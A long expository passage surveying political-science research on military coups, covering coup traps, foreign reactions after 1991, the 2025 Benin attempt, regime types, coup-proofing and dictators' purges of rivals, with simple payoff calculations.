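Bolivia's later history is evidence against a permanently high risk of coups. Powell and Thyne list 23 attempts there up to 2023, all of them by 1984. The following 39 years without an attempt would be almost impossible if the risk had stayed at its earlier level. This does not show that Bolivia was ever in a coup trap, but if it was, something ended the trap.

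Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán think open political competition ends the cycle of coups. In their data, a recent coup raised the risk of another until competitive politics was established. Presidents in uncompetitive systems became safer the longer they went without being overthrown, while in competitive systems the risk was lower on average and changed little over time. This fits Bolivia, which returned to elected civilian government in 1982. Causation could also run partly the other way, since competitive elections are easier to hold once the army has stopped overthrowing the winners.

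Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, develops the argument using more than 320 coups in the same 18 countries from 1900 to 2014, slightly fewer than half of which removed the president. He finds that countries got out of the trap in two ways. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and negotiated a return to elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships. Countries could therefore escape the trap without becoming democracies. In both groups, one side became strong enough, or the sides agreed enough, that officers and their civilian allies could no longer expect to gain from a coup.

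Lehoucq also studied presidents who survived when his statistical model predicted they would fall. He found what he calls an "atmosphere of crisis", in which people widely expected the president to fall. This expectation can help bring about a coup, because officers have little reason to defend a president who seems finished. It may also be part of how the trap works, since people in a country with many recent coups have good reason to expect another.

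Bolivia's long quiet period ended in June 2024, when troops under General Juan José Zúñiga tried and failed to overthrow President Luis Arce. World Politics Review's *Military Coups Aren't the Real Threat to Latin America's Democracies* (2024) reports that Arce had dismissed Zúñiga as head of the military days earlier.

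## After 1991: how the expected foreign reaction affects coups

Plotters also have to consider how foreign governments will react. During the Cold War, these reactions were hard to predict because the United States and the former colonial powers helped some coups, opposed others and ignored many. In 1962, President Kennedy supported a coup in Argentina but opposed one in Peru. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) recounts that when his brother Edward asked him why, Kennedy joked that he had to think for a while to tell the difference.

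When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments had less reason to put up with friendly dictators. The European Union committed itself in 1991 to suspending aid after coups, and did so in Haiti that year, Niger in 1996 and Pakistan in 1999. US law came to require the president to suspend aid after coups too. A successful plotter could now expect his country to lose aid, face sanctions and be suspended from regional organisations. In rare cases, foreign troops might rescue the government he was trying to overthrow.

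### Deterring, defeating and shaping coups

Foreign reactions can deter plotters, help defeat an attempt under way, or change what successful plotters do with power. People often confuse these effects. Sanctions that push a junta into holding elections have still failed to deter the coup, and troops who rescue one president may not discourage the next plot.

In the payoff formula, sanctions on a new junta reduce the gain from success, while a foreign rescue of the government reduces the chance of success. In the first example, success was worth 10 and plotters needed a two-thirds chance of it. If they expect sanctions to cut the gain to 6, they need a chance of about 77 per cent.

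Goemans and Marinov add a second decision, in which a plotter who has seized power either tries to keep it or calls an election. Suppose keeping power is worth 1 to him, he has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it if he tries, and an election would lead to policies worth 0.5 to him. He will try to stay, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. If a loss of aid cuts his chance to 40 per cent, he will call an election instead, and the value of having seized power falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

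He can foresee this, so if the coup has a 60 per cent chance of success and failure is worth nothing, the value of attempting it falls from 0.48 to 0.30. An officer who values the status quo at 0.4 would have attempted the coup before but now will not. One who values it at 0.2 will still attempt it and then hold an election. Goemans and Marinov think this second case describes "guardian" coups such as Portugal's in 1974, in which officers remove an unpopular government and then let people vote.

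### Elections after coups

To test the model, Goemans and Marinov recorded the time from each successful coup to the next competitive election. They counted an election as competitive if opposition parties could take part and the leader's own office was at stake. Such an election followed within five years in 25 per cent of the 167 cases from 1960 to 1990, and in 74 per cent of the 43 cases from 1991 to 2004.

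On these figures, coups followed by elections rose from about 1.4 a year to 2.3 a year, while coups without elections fell from about four a year to less than one. If the share had risen only because foreign pressure deterred plotters who wanted to stay in power, coups followed by elections would not have become more frequent. Some successful plotters therefore seem to have behaved differently from their predecessors, although elections were also spreading to countries that had not had coups.

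The best evidence that foreign pressure mattered comes from comparing countries by aid dependence, which Goemans and Marinov measured as aid as a share of GDP. Before 1991, aid dependence made no clear difference to how soon elections followed a coup. From 1991 to 2001, a highly dependent country had a 30 per cent chance of holding an election in a given year, compared with 12 per cent for a country with very little aid. If poor, aid-dependent countries were more inclined to hold elections anyway, the same gap should have appeared during the Cold War.

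However, the gap between 12 and 30 per cent is probably too wide. It compares countries two standard deviations below and above the average level of aid, and judging by the averages for the whole period, the lower level of aid would be below zero.

Donors partly carried out their threats. Aid fell by about 20 per cent after coups in the later period, whereas it had not changed on average after earlier ones, and it recovered better in countries that held elections. When Major Daouda Malam Wanké took over Niger in 1999, aid paid for about 80 per cent of the government's operating budget. He promised the European Union early elections and asked for aid.

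The coup leader was out of power after 76 per cent of the post-coup elections held since the Cold War. But an election does not guarantee a lasting democracy. In *Economic Interdependence and Post-Coup Democratization*, Chacha and Powell (2016) found that 16 to 25 per cent of governments formed by coups were democratic by the fifth year, depending on the measure. Their data start in 1950, so they include many coups from before donors asked for elections.

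After Mali's coup of March 2012, The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) cited Goemans and Marinov's research as grounds for optimism, because Mali depended on Western aid. Mali held an election the next year, and Ibrahim Keïta won it. Soldiers overthrew him in 2020, and this time the junta resisted pressure to hold an election.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker. If the threat of losing aid discouraged plotters, successful coups should have become rarer in aid-dependent countries after 1991. Goemans and Marinov found no clear link in their 2011 draft, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. They still argue in the published version, *Coups and Democracy* (2013), that foreign pressure helps explain the decline in coups. That is plausible, but the decline began in the 1980s, and they acknowledge that rising incomes and more professional armies may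 also have contributed.

### US signals and coups in Latin America

Foreign governments can also encourage coups. Thyne (2010) tested this for Latin America from 1960 to 1999 in *Supporter of stability or agent of agitation?* Coups were more likely when the United States signalled hostility towards a government and less likely when it signalled support. Most historians of the region already believed this, but earlier statistical research on coups had looked almost entirely at conditions inside each country.

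The signals mattered more when they specifically mentioned the military, when they came in the middle of a US president's term, and when the country depended heavily on the US economy. This makes sense if officers were trying to judge whether Washington would accept a new government. But US officials may have tended to criticise governments that were already in trouble, in which case some of the coups would have happened anyway.

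Stationing American troops in a country may signal how the United States would react to a coup more convincingly than statements do. Allen, Campbell and colleagues (2023) found that between 1951 and 2019, coups were less likely in countries that hosted American troops. They suggest that the troops strengthen the government and its security forces and make a successful coup less rewarding. The United States may also prefer to station troops in stable countries, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

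### Regional rules against coups

African governments began to write common rules against coups around 2000. At a summit in Lomé in July 2000, the leaders of the Organization of African Unity (OAU) adopted a framework for responding to coups, which they described as a threat to peace and a serious setback for democracy (OAU 2000). They also made the rejection of unconstitutional changes of government a founding principle of the OAU's successor, the African Union.

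The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* later set out what this meant. Article 23, which appears in the African Court's *Definitions of unconstitutional changes of government*, prohibits overthrowing democratically elected governments by coup or replacing them with mercenaries or rebels. It also applies to leaders who refuse to step down after losing a fair election, or who change the constitution in ways that infringe the principles of democratic change. The charter therefore covers some self-coups, but its wording leaves it unclear whether coups against dictators are covered.

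In practice the African Union suspends a country after a coup and demands that the coup's leaders not stand for election. According to the military magazine ADF, coup leaders increasingly ignore that demand. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc, can go further and send troops under a protocol its members adopted in 1999.

Many regional organisations have democracy clauses, which let them penalise a member whose elected government falls to a coup. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras in 2009, for example, but the president the army had removed never returned to office. Chacha and Powell cite a global study by Jacob Wobig suggesting that these clauses contributed to the decline in coups, and an argument by Powell and others that the African Union's ban deters plotters. Both effects are hard to isolate because organisations adopted such rules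 around the time the Cold War ended and democracy spread.

### How long coup governments last

A hostile foreign reaction might also shorten a coup leader's time in power. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, tested this with data on foreign and domestic responses to coups. They found that international responses strongly influenced how long coup leaders lasted, especially responses from powerful actors. They also found tentative evidence that individual states mattered most during the Cold War and international organisations afterwards. However, foreign governments may be more willing to condemn a leader who already looks likely to fall, which would make condemnation seem more effective than it is.

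According to *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* (Thyne and Hitch, 2020), coup leaders with support from democratic countries have a reason to hold elections and keep that support, while those condemned by outsiders tend to become more authoritarian to survive. This seems to conflict with the evidence on aid, but in those cases donors offered to restore aid if the junta held elections. A junta that expects condemnation whatever it does has no such incentive to hold them.

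Before a coup, foreign governments want plotters to expect severe and lasting punishment, but afterwards they may get better results by offering the junta a way out. If plotters expect that offer, the threat of punishment will worry them less.

### Benin in December 2025

Early on 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri of the National Guard attacked the residence of Benin's president, Patrice Talon, in Cotonou. Some of them stormed the state television station and announced that they had removed Talon. Ford (2025) reports in *Benin* that the soldiers also kidnapped two senior commanders, including the army's chief of staff, General Abou Issa.

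The soldiers guarding the residence held out. Their commander, Colonel Dieudonné Tevoedjre, gave his account in AFP's *French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup* (2025). He estimated that there were about 100 mutineers, who had armoured vehicles but won no wider support in the army. Other Beninese units helped retake key points in the city during the day. Nigerian aircraft attacked after the mutineers had retreated to a camp in a residential area, and French special forces helped with the final clearing operations.

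Talon's government had asked Nigeria for air support and then for ground troops, according to African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025). Benin's foreign minister said the air strikes were meant to destroy the mutineers' armoured vehicles before they could leave the barracks. ECOWAS's *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025), issued the same day, invoked the bloc's 1999 protocol and ordered in troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone.

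Tevoedjre had reason to give his own men the credit, but the order of events supports his account. By the time of the air strikes, the mutineers had failed to capture President Talon and the rest of the army had not joined them. Foreign help probably made their defeat quicker and more certain, but they might well have lost without it. The foreign help also depended on Talon's escape. If the mutineers had captured him in the first hour, he could not have asked for help, and Nigeria would have had to decide whether to attack the soldiers holding him.

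The rules had not deterred Tigri, although a single attempt is little evidence of how many other officers they discouraged. Talon's finance minister, Romuald Wadagni, succeeded him in 2026 after an election that the main opposition party could not contest. The intervention thus preserved the constitutional order but did not make it more democratic. allAfrica's *Bénin* (2026) reports that by the first anniversary of the attempt, the authorities had arrested about 80 people, but Tigri was still at large.

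### Why uneven enforcement weakens deterrence

The intervention in Benin was an exception, and African Business describes it as the first military intervention to stop a coup under the 1999 protocol. The month before, soldiers had overthrown the president of Guinea-Bissau, another ECOWAS member. In *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, the Crisis Group analyst Nnamdi Obasi also lists coups in Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali and Niger. In Niger, the bloc's sanctions and threats in 2023 failed to restore the president. The juntas of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso resisted pressure to hold elections, formed their own alliance and left ECOWAS in January 2025, so the bloc can no longer threaten to suspend them.

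Obasi thinks Nigeria intervened in Benin partly to protect trade and security cooperation with a neighbour and partly to recover the prestige it had lost over Niger. CFR (2025) adds that another junta would have left Nigeria nearly encircled by military governments. Plotters in a country that matters less to Nigeria have less reason to expect it to send aircraft against them.

A small chance of foreign intervention may not deter plotters. Suppose they have an 80 per cent chance of success without intervention and a 40 per cent chance with it. If they are sure that foreign troops will come, their chance is well below the two thirds they need. If they expect troops in only one case out of four, it is 70 per cent, and the coup is worth attempting.

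Plotters can often tell whether foreign governments are likely to make an exception for their country, which weakens the deterrent. After Egypt's army removed President Morsi in 2013, President Obama avoided using the word "coup" and US aid continued. Thyne and Hitch use the case to show how rarely governments apply their own rules consistently. Officers in another strategically important country could reasonably expect similar treatment. Uncertainty about the foreign reaction may still put off cautious plotters, since they could be killed if the coup fails.

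Juntas have also found other sources of support. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* describes how civilians in West Africa mobilised to help new juntas withstand international opposition. Some juntas also have foreign allies, such as Russia, which helped Niger's junta in 2026. Goemans and Marinov ended their main analysis in 2001, partly to avoid the effects of China's growing presence in developing countries. Their results may therefore describe an unusual decade in which Western donors had few competitors.

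Governments that oppose coups also tend to make peace with juntas that last. At a summit in December 2025, ECOWAS leaders praised the deployment to Benin and expressed satisfaction with the transition in Guinea, where the coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, was himself running for president. Six months later, Benin's president, Wadagni, visited the juntas of Niger and Burkina Faso. Africanews' *Benin president visits Niger, Burkina, following coup tensions* (2026) treats the trip as a sign of easing tensions. Wadagni also had a practical reason to go, since jihadists were crossing into Benin from both countries.

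## 1999 to 2012: regime type, personal rule and coup-proofing

Few rulers can count on foreign troops to rescue them, so most have to guard against coups themselves. Coups accounted for 75 per cent of irregular removals of leaders between 1960 and 2005, civil wars for 10 per cent and popular protest for 6 per cent, according to Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*. From 1999, researchers looked more closely at which kinds of government are most exposed to coups, and at whether rulers' precautions against their own armies work.

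### Three kinds of dictatorship

Geddes (1999) argued in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* that dictatorships differ from one another as much as they differ from democracies. She classified 163 dictatorships by who controls access to office and has a say in policy. In a military regime, such as Brazil's from 1964 to 1985, a group of officers chooses the ruler. In a single-party regime, such as Mexico's under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, a party controls officials' careers. In a personalist regime, such as Idi Amin's in Uganda, one leader decides who holds office and what policies to adopt, even if he is a military officer or has founded a party. Amin was a general, but his fellow officers did not control his government.

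Geddes used simple games to explain why these regimes break down in different ways. She argued that most officers care more about keeping the army united than about whether it governs. In her example, a minority of officers wants to seize power and the majority would rather stay in barracks. The majority gets a payoff of 5 if everyone stays in barracks, 4 if the whole army joins the coup, and 3 if the minority acts alone and fails. The minority's payoffs for the same three outcomes are 4, 5 and −20.

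Each side therefore does best by doing what the other does. If the plotters can convince the majority that the coup is going ahead with wide support, the majority will join, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. A small group can therefore bring along an army that did not want a coup. But if the others hold back, the plotters face disaster. In Spain in 1981, plotters seized the parliament and expected the rest of the army to accept it. King Juan Carlos telephoned senior commanders to say he would resist. From his calls, they could also infer what their colleagues were likely to do, and the coup failed.

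Military regimes are fragile for the same reason. Once officers govern, another faction can move first against them, and most of the army may again go along.

Party officials have less reason to split. In Geddes's example, the leader's faction gets 10 and its rivals get 8 if they share office. If the leader's faction shuts its rivals out, it gets 9 and they get 3. If both lose power, they get nothing. Leaders of established parties therefore tend to share office with their rivals.

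In a personalist regime, the leader's friends and relatives owe him their positions and would probably lose them if he fell. Geddes expected them to stay loyal unless an economic collapse left him unable to reward them. She thought such regimes were more vulnerable to the leader's death and to violent overthrow.

### Which dictatorships have the most coups

The following rates come from a later version of Geddes's classification combined with Powell and Thyne's list of 491 coup attempts. The last column is a rough calculation from the overall base rate of 4 per cent.

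| | Share of all country-years | Share of coup attempts | Approximate risk of an attempt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 5.6% | 22% | 16% |
| Personalist regimes | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Single-party regimes | 22.6% | 16.7% | 3% |

Military regimes face coup attempts most often, as Geddes's theory suggests, and fellow officers carry out most of the removals of military rulers. But the success rate is close to half in all three regime types. Plotters may wait until their odds are good enough, in which case weaker regimes would face more attempts but not a higher success rate.

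Part of the gap arises because many military regimes are poor and have had a recent coup. After controlling for such differences, Powell estimated a yearly risk of 5.5 per cent for military regimes, about double the 2.7 per cent for others. He found little sign that military rule affected whether attempts succeeded.

The rate for personalist regimes is harder to reconcile with the loyalty Geddes expected. One explanation is that many of the plotters are officers outside the leader's circle, who have less to lose. Her definitions also affect the comparison, because she called a regime personalist only once one leader had won the struggle with his colleagues. If they overthrew him before then, the coup counted as one against a military regime. Personal rulers therefore look safer than juntas partly because the comparison leaves out the men who tried to become personal rulers and failed. The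 same problem would arise in judging whether one person's control of an AI company makes it more stable.

A dictator who sets up a party does not necessarily gain the protection from coups that an established ruling party provides. In *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth find that parties and legislatures deter only reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the regime and make up fewer than 38 per cent of attempts. A ruling party can satisfy an ambitious minister with a share of power, but this is unlikely to deter an officer who wants to abolish the party.

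### Why democracies have few coups

About 92 per cent of recorded coups happened in autocracies. That figure must be based on a broader definition of autocracy than Geddes's three types, which account for only about 62 per cent of attempts. It also does not show that democracy prevents coups, since democracies tend to be richer and may have had fewer coups for that reason.

Bell (2016), in *Coup d'Etat and Democracy*, argued that democracy has opposing effects on coups because courts, legislatures and laws limit what a leader can do to political rivals. Rivals who do not expect to be jailed have less reason to attempt a coup, but the leader is also less able to stop one. Bell concluded that these limits do not make attempts less frequent, and that attempts against democracies are much more likely to succeed.

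Another possible reason coups succeed more often in democracies is that plotters there attempt only the more promising ones. Officers who expect a purge will accept worse odds, and fear of a purge is probably more common under dictators. This difference would raise the success rate in democracies even if they were no easier to overthrow.

Powell's results conflict with Bell's on both points. He found fewer attempts in full democracies and no clear relationship between democracy and success. They were measuring slightly different things, since Bell's argument is about limits on the leader's power and Powell used a general score for how democratic a country is.

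### Governments between democracy and dictatorship

Powell used scores from Polity, a dataset that rates governments from −10 for the most autocratic to +10 for the most democratic. He estimated a yearly coup risk of 5.8 per cent for a country with a score of 0, 3.4 per cent for a score of −6 or +6, and 1.1 per cent at either extreme. Researchers call governments in the middle of the scale "hybrid regimes" or "anocracies".

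The usual explanation is that established democracies and entrenched dictatorships are protected from coups in different ways. Voters and officers are more likely to accept an elected government's right to rule, while a dictator who has consolidated power can find and punish plotters. A hybrid government may have neither advantage. For instance, it may have rigged its last election but still face opposition politicians who are free to talk to discontented generals.

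The symmetry of these figures comes partly from Powell's method. He squared the Polity score, which gives −10 and +10 the same value, and the separate effect of the unsquared score was not statistically significant. The data support a higher coup risk in the middle of the scale, but they provide less evidence about whether strict dictatorships are as safe from coups as full democracies.

Countries often pass through the middle of the scale while an old regime is collapsing or a new one is taking shape, and that upheaval could cause both the middle score and the coup. In a dissertation on emerging democracies, Cho argues that their ability to overcome the threat of coups depends on how the previous dictatorship organised and controlled the army. If so, two countries with the same score could face very different risks.

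### How rulers protect themselves

Rulers can try to make officers less willing to attempt a coup or less able to carry one out. Researchers call these measures coup-proofing, and most rulers who use them combine several.

Coup-proofing often begins with appointments. Saddam Hussein relied on Sunni Arabs from his home region of Iraq, who had reason to fear what would happen to them without him. But favouring one group creates grievances in the others. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi gave members of his own Kalenjin group positions throughout the army. The air force, where most men were still Luo or Kikuyu, attempted a coup in 1982.

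Payment gives soldiers who have no personal tie to the ruler less reason to attempt a coup. It can include salaries, new weapons, state jobs and smaller favours, such as the subsidised beer that Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia gave his soldiers. In the payoff formula, these benefits raise the value of the status quo.

Counterbalancing divides armed force among rival units, such as a presidential guard, an armed police force and the regular army. Plotters then have to win over several organisations or risk fighting them. The size of the rival force matters as much as its existence. Kenya's General Service Unit was a quarter the size of the army, while Togo's gendarmerie, with about 750 members, was less than a tenth the size of the army.

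Rotation moves officers to new posts before they can build a loyal following. Muammar Gaddafi changed his commanders often and without warning in the 1980s. He also banned exercises with live ammunition and did not let the army form permanent divisions, so few officers had experience commanding a large force. Some rulers also purge officers they distrust.

Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in Zaire in 1965, first tried to build a professional army. In October 1966 his senior officers forced him to dismiss his prime minister, Colonel Léonard Mulamba, and he began to fear them. He more than doubled spending per soldier by 1975, promoted men by ethnicity and created several separate forces, including a Special Presidential Division and a Civil Guard. By 1980, Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries on Powell's measures of counterbalancing, and Mobutu ruled for more than 30 years in all.

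### Testing whether coup-proofing works

Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer published the first large statistical study of counterbalancing in 2003. They measured it by comparing the number and size of a country's paramilitary forces with those of its regular army. According to Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* (2014), they found that regimes at higher risk of a coup had more coup-proofing units.

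This makes it hard to judge whether the units work. Suppose that some countries have a 10 per cent yearly risk of a coup and that counterbalancing cuts it to 6 per cent, while safer countries have a 2 per cent risk and do not counterbalance. A simple comparison would show that coups are three times as frequent in the countries that counterbalance, even though the policy prevented four in ten of the coups they would otherwise have had.

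Belkin and Schofer's data also covered only 1966 to 1986, and the two had estimated about three quarters of the values from figures for other years. Their single score combined the number of rival forces with the number of men in them, so it could not show which mattered more.

Powell tested both counterbalancing and payment in a dissertation and a journal article published in 2012. The dissertation covers 151 countries from the early 1960s to 2008. He estimated what made coup attempts more likely and what made them more likely to succeed. His model links the two steps because plotters do not choose their moments at random.

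Spending on soldiers had the clearest effect. The yearly risk of a coup attempt was 3.3 per cent in a country that spent little per soldier (the 20th percentile) and 1.9 per cent in one that spent a lot (the 80th). Going from the 20th to the 80th percentile in armoured vehicles per soldier cut the risk by 31 per cent.

Counterbalancing did not clearly reduce coup attempts, but it made them less likely to succeed. The chance of success fell from 69 to 36 per cent as counterbalancing rose from low to high on Belkin and Schofer's measure, and from 77 to 22 per cent with more separate ground forces. Both effects are uncertain because they met only the 10 per cent standard of statistical significance, looser than the usual 5 per cent, and the first rests on just 83 attempts. The journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), is more favourable to counterbalancing.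 It covers the years up to 2000 and concludes that both strategies deter coups.

Powell also found that national income made no clear difference to the risk of an attempt once he controlled for spending per soldier. Without that control, he found more attempts in poorer countries, as other researchers had. He concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the importance of wealth. But wealth still matters indirectly if rich countries have fewer coups because they can afford to pay their soldiers. Neither democracy nor coup-proofing did well in later robustness tests by Gassebner and colleagues, so Powell's findings may depend on his choice of control variables.

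### Does a well-funded army become more dangerous?

Powell expected better pay and equipment for soldiers to reduce coup attempts but raise their success rate. Well-funded soldiers might have less wish to rebel, but a larger share of the attempts that still took place would succeed because the rebels would be better equipped.

The dissertation did not support the second half. Higher spending per soldier was associated with fewer attempts and a lower chance of success, while armoured vehicles had no clear effect on success. Powell suggests that when the army as a whole is content, most soldiers will resist a coup by the few who are not, and both sides will have the better weapons.

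Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022), in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, reached a similar conclusion about coup attempts using data from 1979 to 2019. Armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier attempted fewer coups. The researchers argue that heavy weapons make a failure to coordinate more dangerous, because a coup that splits the army could end with tank crews firing on one another.

Training may affect coup risk differently from pay, because an officer who falls out with the government may lose his pay but keeps his skills, contacts and prestige. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* links US training of foreign soldiers to more coup attempts and a higher chance of success in countries where civilian institutions are weak. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had trained in the United States. However, the United States may train more soldiers in countries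 that are already unstable, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

### When a rival force provokes a coup

Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) studied counterbalancing using new data on security forces and 16 case studies. Like Powell's dissertation, it found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed but does not reduce the number of attempts. It also found that creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

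Powell emphasised that rival forces make it harder for plotters to organise, but De Bruin found that they mainly give some soldiers a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard may lose their jobs or their lives if the president falls, so they have less reason to join whichever side seems to be winning. For example, the guards at the Beninese president's residence held out in 2025. But such units can also turn on the ruler, as Niger's presidential guard did in 2023.

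Counterbalancing may fail to deter plotters, even if it lowers their chance of success, because a rival force is one of the corporate grievances that Nordlinger thought led to coups. Officers have reason to attempt a coup before the new force is ready, which would explain why the danger is greatest in the first year.

Even so, rival forces may make the ruler safer overall. If a country has a 4 per cent yearly risk of a coup attempt and rival forces cut the chance of success from 69 to 36 per cent, the ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup falls from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent. Attempts would have to become almost twice as frequent to cancel the benefit.

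According to The Strategy Bridge's review, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin's 2020 book compares four governments that created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Ghana and Mali, while those of Sierra Leone and Cuba survived. In Ghana, Nkrumah's guard regiment had angered the army. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, argues that the timing of counterbalancing is essential and examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's ability to counterbalance. Rulers may be safer creating a new force when the officers most likely to resist have just been defeated.

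### Weaker armies and civil war

Coup-proofing makes an army worse at fighting for some of the same reasons it makes a coup harder. A ruler who promotes loyal officers over able ones gets less competent commanders. Rotation stops officers from getting to know their troops. Powell (2014), in *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force*, points out that rival forces take money from the regular army and have trouble working together. Gaddafi's special guard helped him survive a coup attempt in 1984, but his army lost a war to Chad despite having much better weapons.

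A weak army also gives rebels a better chance. Powell found that efforts to prevent coups in Africa raised the risk of civil war. His later study of dictatorships worldwide from 1971 to 2011, *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (2017), found that heavy coup-proofing went with a considerably higher risk of civil war only where the risk of a coup was also high. Most coup-proofed governments have some good troops, but a ruler who fears a coup will keep them in the capital.

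Iraqi leaders have made both choices. Saddam Hussein's army performed badly in the war with Iran in the 1980s until Iranian troops came within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad. He then relaxed his controls, expanded the Republican Guard, gave it advanced training and sent most of it to fight, with much better results. In 2014, as many as 30,000 Iraqi soldiers fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had built up a special operations force of about 10,000 under his own control, but that August, amid rumours of a coup, he deployed elite troops around Baghdad.

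Rival forces can also turn a failed coup into a longer war. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin's book finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that the risk is higher when the ruler has an armed counterweight. Guards who resist may save the president, or may only prevent the plotters from winning quickly.

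## 2009 to 2017: rivalry within ruling groups, tenure and succession

Loyal guards and rival forces can protect a ruler from the rest of the army, but not always from the people who govern with him. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions, and that almost half involved the military. From 2009, researchers paid more attention to the bargain between a dictator and his closest allies and to why those allies so often let him become too strong to remove.

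### Svolik's model of power-sharing

The political scientist Milan Svolik gave an influential account of rivalry within ruling groups in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). A dictator needs generals, ministers and party leaders to govern, so he promises them a share of the jobs, money and influence. No court will enforce that promise, and Boix and Svolik (2009) treat the threat of rebellion as the allies' only means of punishing him if he breaks it. The board of an AI company that dismisses its chief executive, by contrast, can ask a judge to enforce the decision.

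The ruler wants more than his agreed share, and he can take it in small steps, for example by giving a key command to a loyalist. Each step also makes a future coup less likely to succeed. The allies know when a colleague has lost his post, but not whether the colleague was incompetent or the ruler is building a personal following.

The allies could die attempting a coup, so they will not try one at every suspicion. But if they never act, the ruler will keep taking more power. They have to act on incomplete evidence, so some rulers get away with a power grab. Others may fall because their allies mistake an innocent decision for one, a danger Kim and Sudduth also point out.

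The payoff formula shows why the threat fades. As before, let success be worth 10 to the allies and failure −20. Suppose letting a power grab pass is worth −5, because it leaves them more vulnerable to the ruler. They will then attempt a coup if its chance of success is above one half. Suppose this chance starts at 75 per cent and falls by ten points with each completed grab. The ruler's first three grabs are dangerous, since the allies will attempt a coup if they notice. After the third, a coup has only a 45 per cent chance of success, so the allies will not attempt one and the ruler can take more power openly.

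If the allies notice 30 per cent of grabs, the ruler has about a one-in-three chance of completing all three unnoticed. With one grab a year, the risk that a coup removes him is 22.5 per cent in the first year, 19.5 per cent in the second, 16.5 per cent in the third and zero after that. Real risks are much lower, but Svolik's theory predicts the same pattern, in which rulers who survive the early years become safer. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still remove the ruler and "established" once they cannot.

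In *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik (2012) uses Stalin as an example of a ruler who escaped his allies' control. Stalin began as a little-known associate of more famous revolutionaries. He gradually defeated his rivals in the leadership and eventually brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority.

A falling risk among surviving rulers does not prove the theory. Sorting could produce the same pattern, as with the coup trap, if some dictators were strong from their first day and the weak ones fell early. Evidence of what rulers do to their rivals, and when, is therefore more useful.

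### When dictators purge their rivals

Many purges are public, although the ruler in Svolik's model relies on secrecy. Saddam Hussein had the names of suspected officers announced in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth (2016) asks why the victims' friends don't retaliate.

Generals sometimes respond to dismissal with a coup. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters in the army took control of the country within 17 hours. A ruler who fears a coup therefore has a strong reason not to dismiss a popular general, even though that is the general he would gain most from removing.

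Sudduth's answer is that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. Her model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how hard to purge, and the officers decide whether to attempt a coup at once, with a chance of success p₁. The purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while. If the officers wait, their chance in the second period is:

p₂ / (1 + c)

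Here p₂ is the chance they would have had without a purge, and c is the severity of the purge. They will tolerate the purge as long as their chance with the purge is at least p₁, so the harshest purge they will tolerate is c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose that a coup has a 20 per cent chance of success now but would have a 50 per cent chance next year. The ruler can purge up to c = 1.5 without provoking a coup, because that cuts next year's chance to 0.5/(1 + 1.5), or 20 per cent, and the officers gain nothing by acting now. They wait, and never get the 50 per cent chance they were waiting for. If their chance is already 50 per cent and would stay there without a purge, any purge gives them a reason to act immediately.

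To test this, Sudduth needed moments when officers were temporarily weak, and she argued that they are weakest just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support the new ruler, so an officer asked to join a countercoup will expect it to fail. This information becomes less reliable as loyalties change.

She used news reports to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted dismissals and demotions of officers or security ministers who were popular with colleagues, opposed the ruler's policies or were suspected of plotting. These occurred in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule in her data. Rulers who came to power by coup purged most at the start. For about their first six years, they were significantly more likely to purge than other dictators.

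This result does not seem to arise simply because new juntas punish the men they have just defeated. Sudduth left out the punishment of officers who had fought against the coup, and the result also held when she excluded purges of people tied to the old government. Some of those purged had helped the new ruler take power. Gaafar Nimeiry, for instance, dismissed three of the officers who had carried out Sudan's 1969 coup with him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, then attempted a coup of his own, but too few others joined him.

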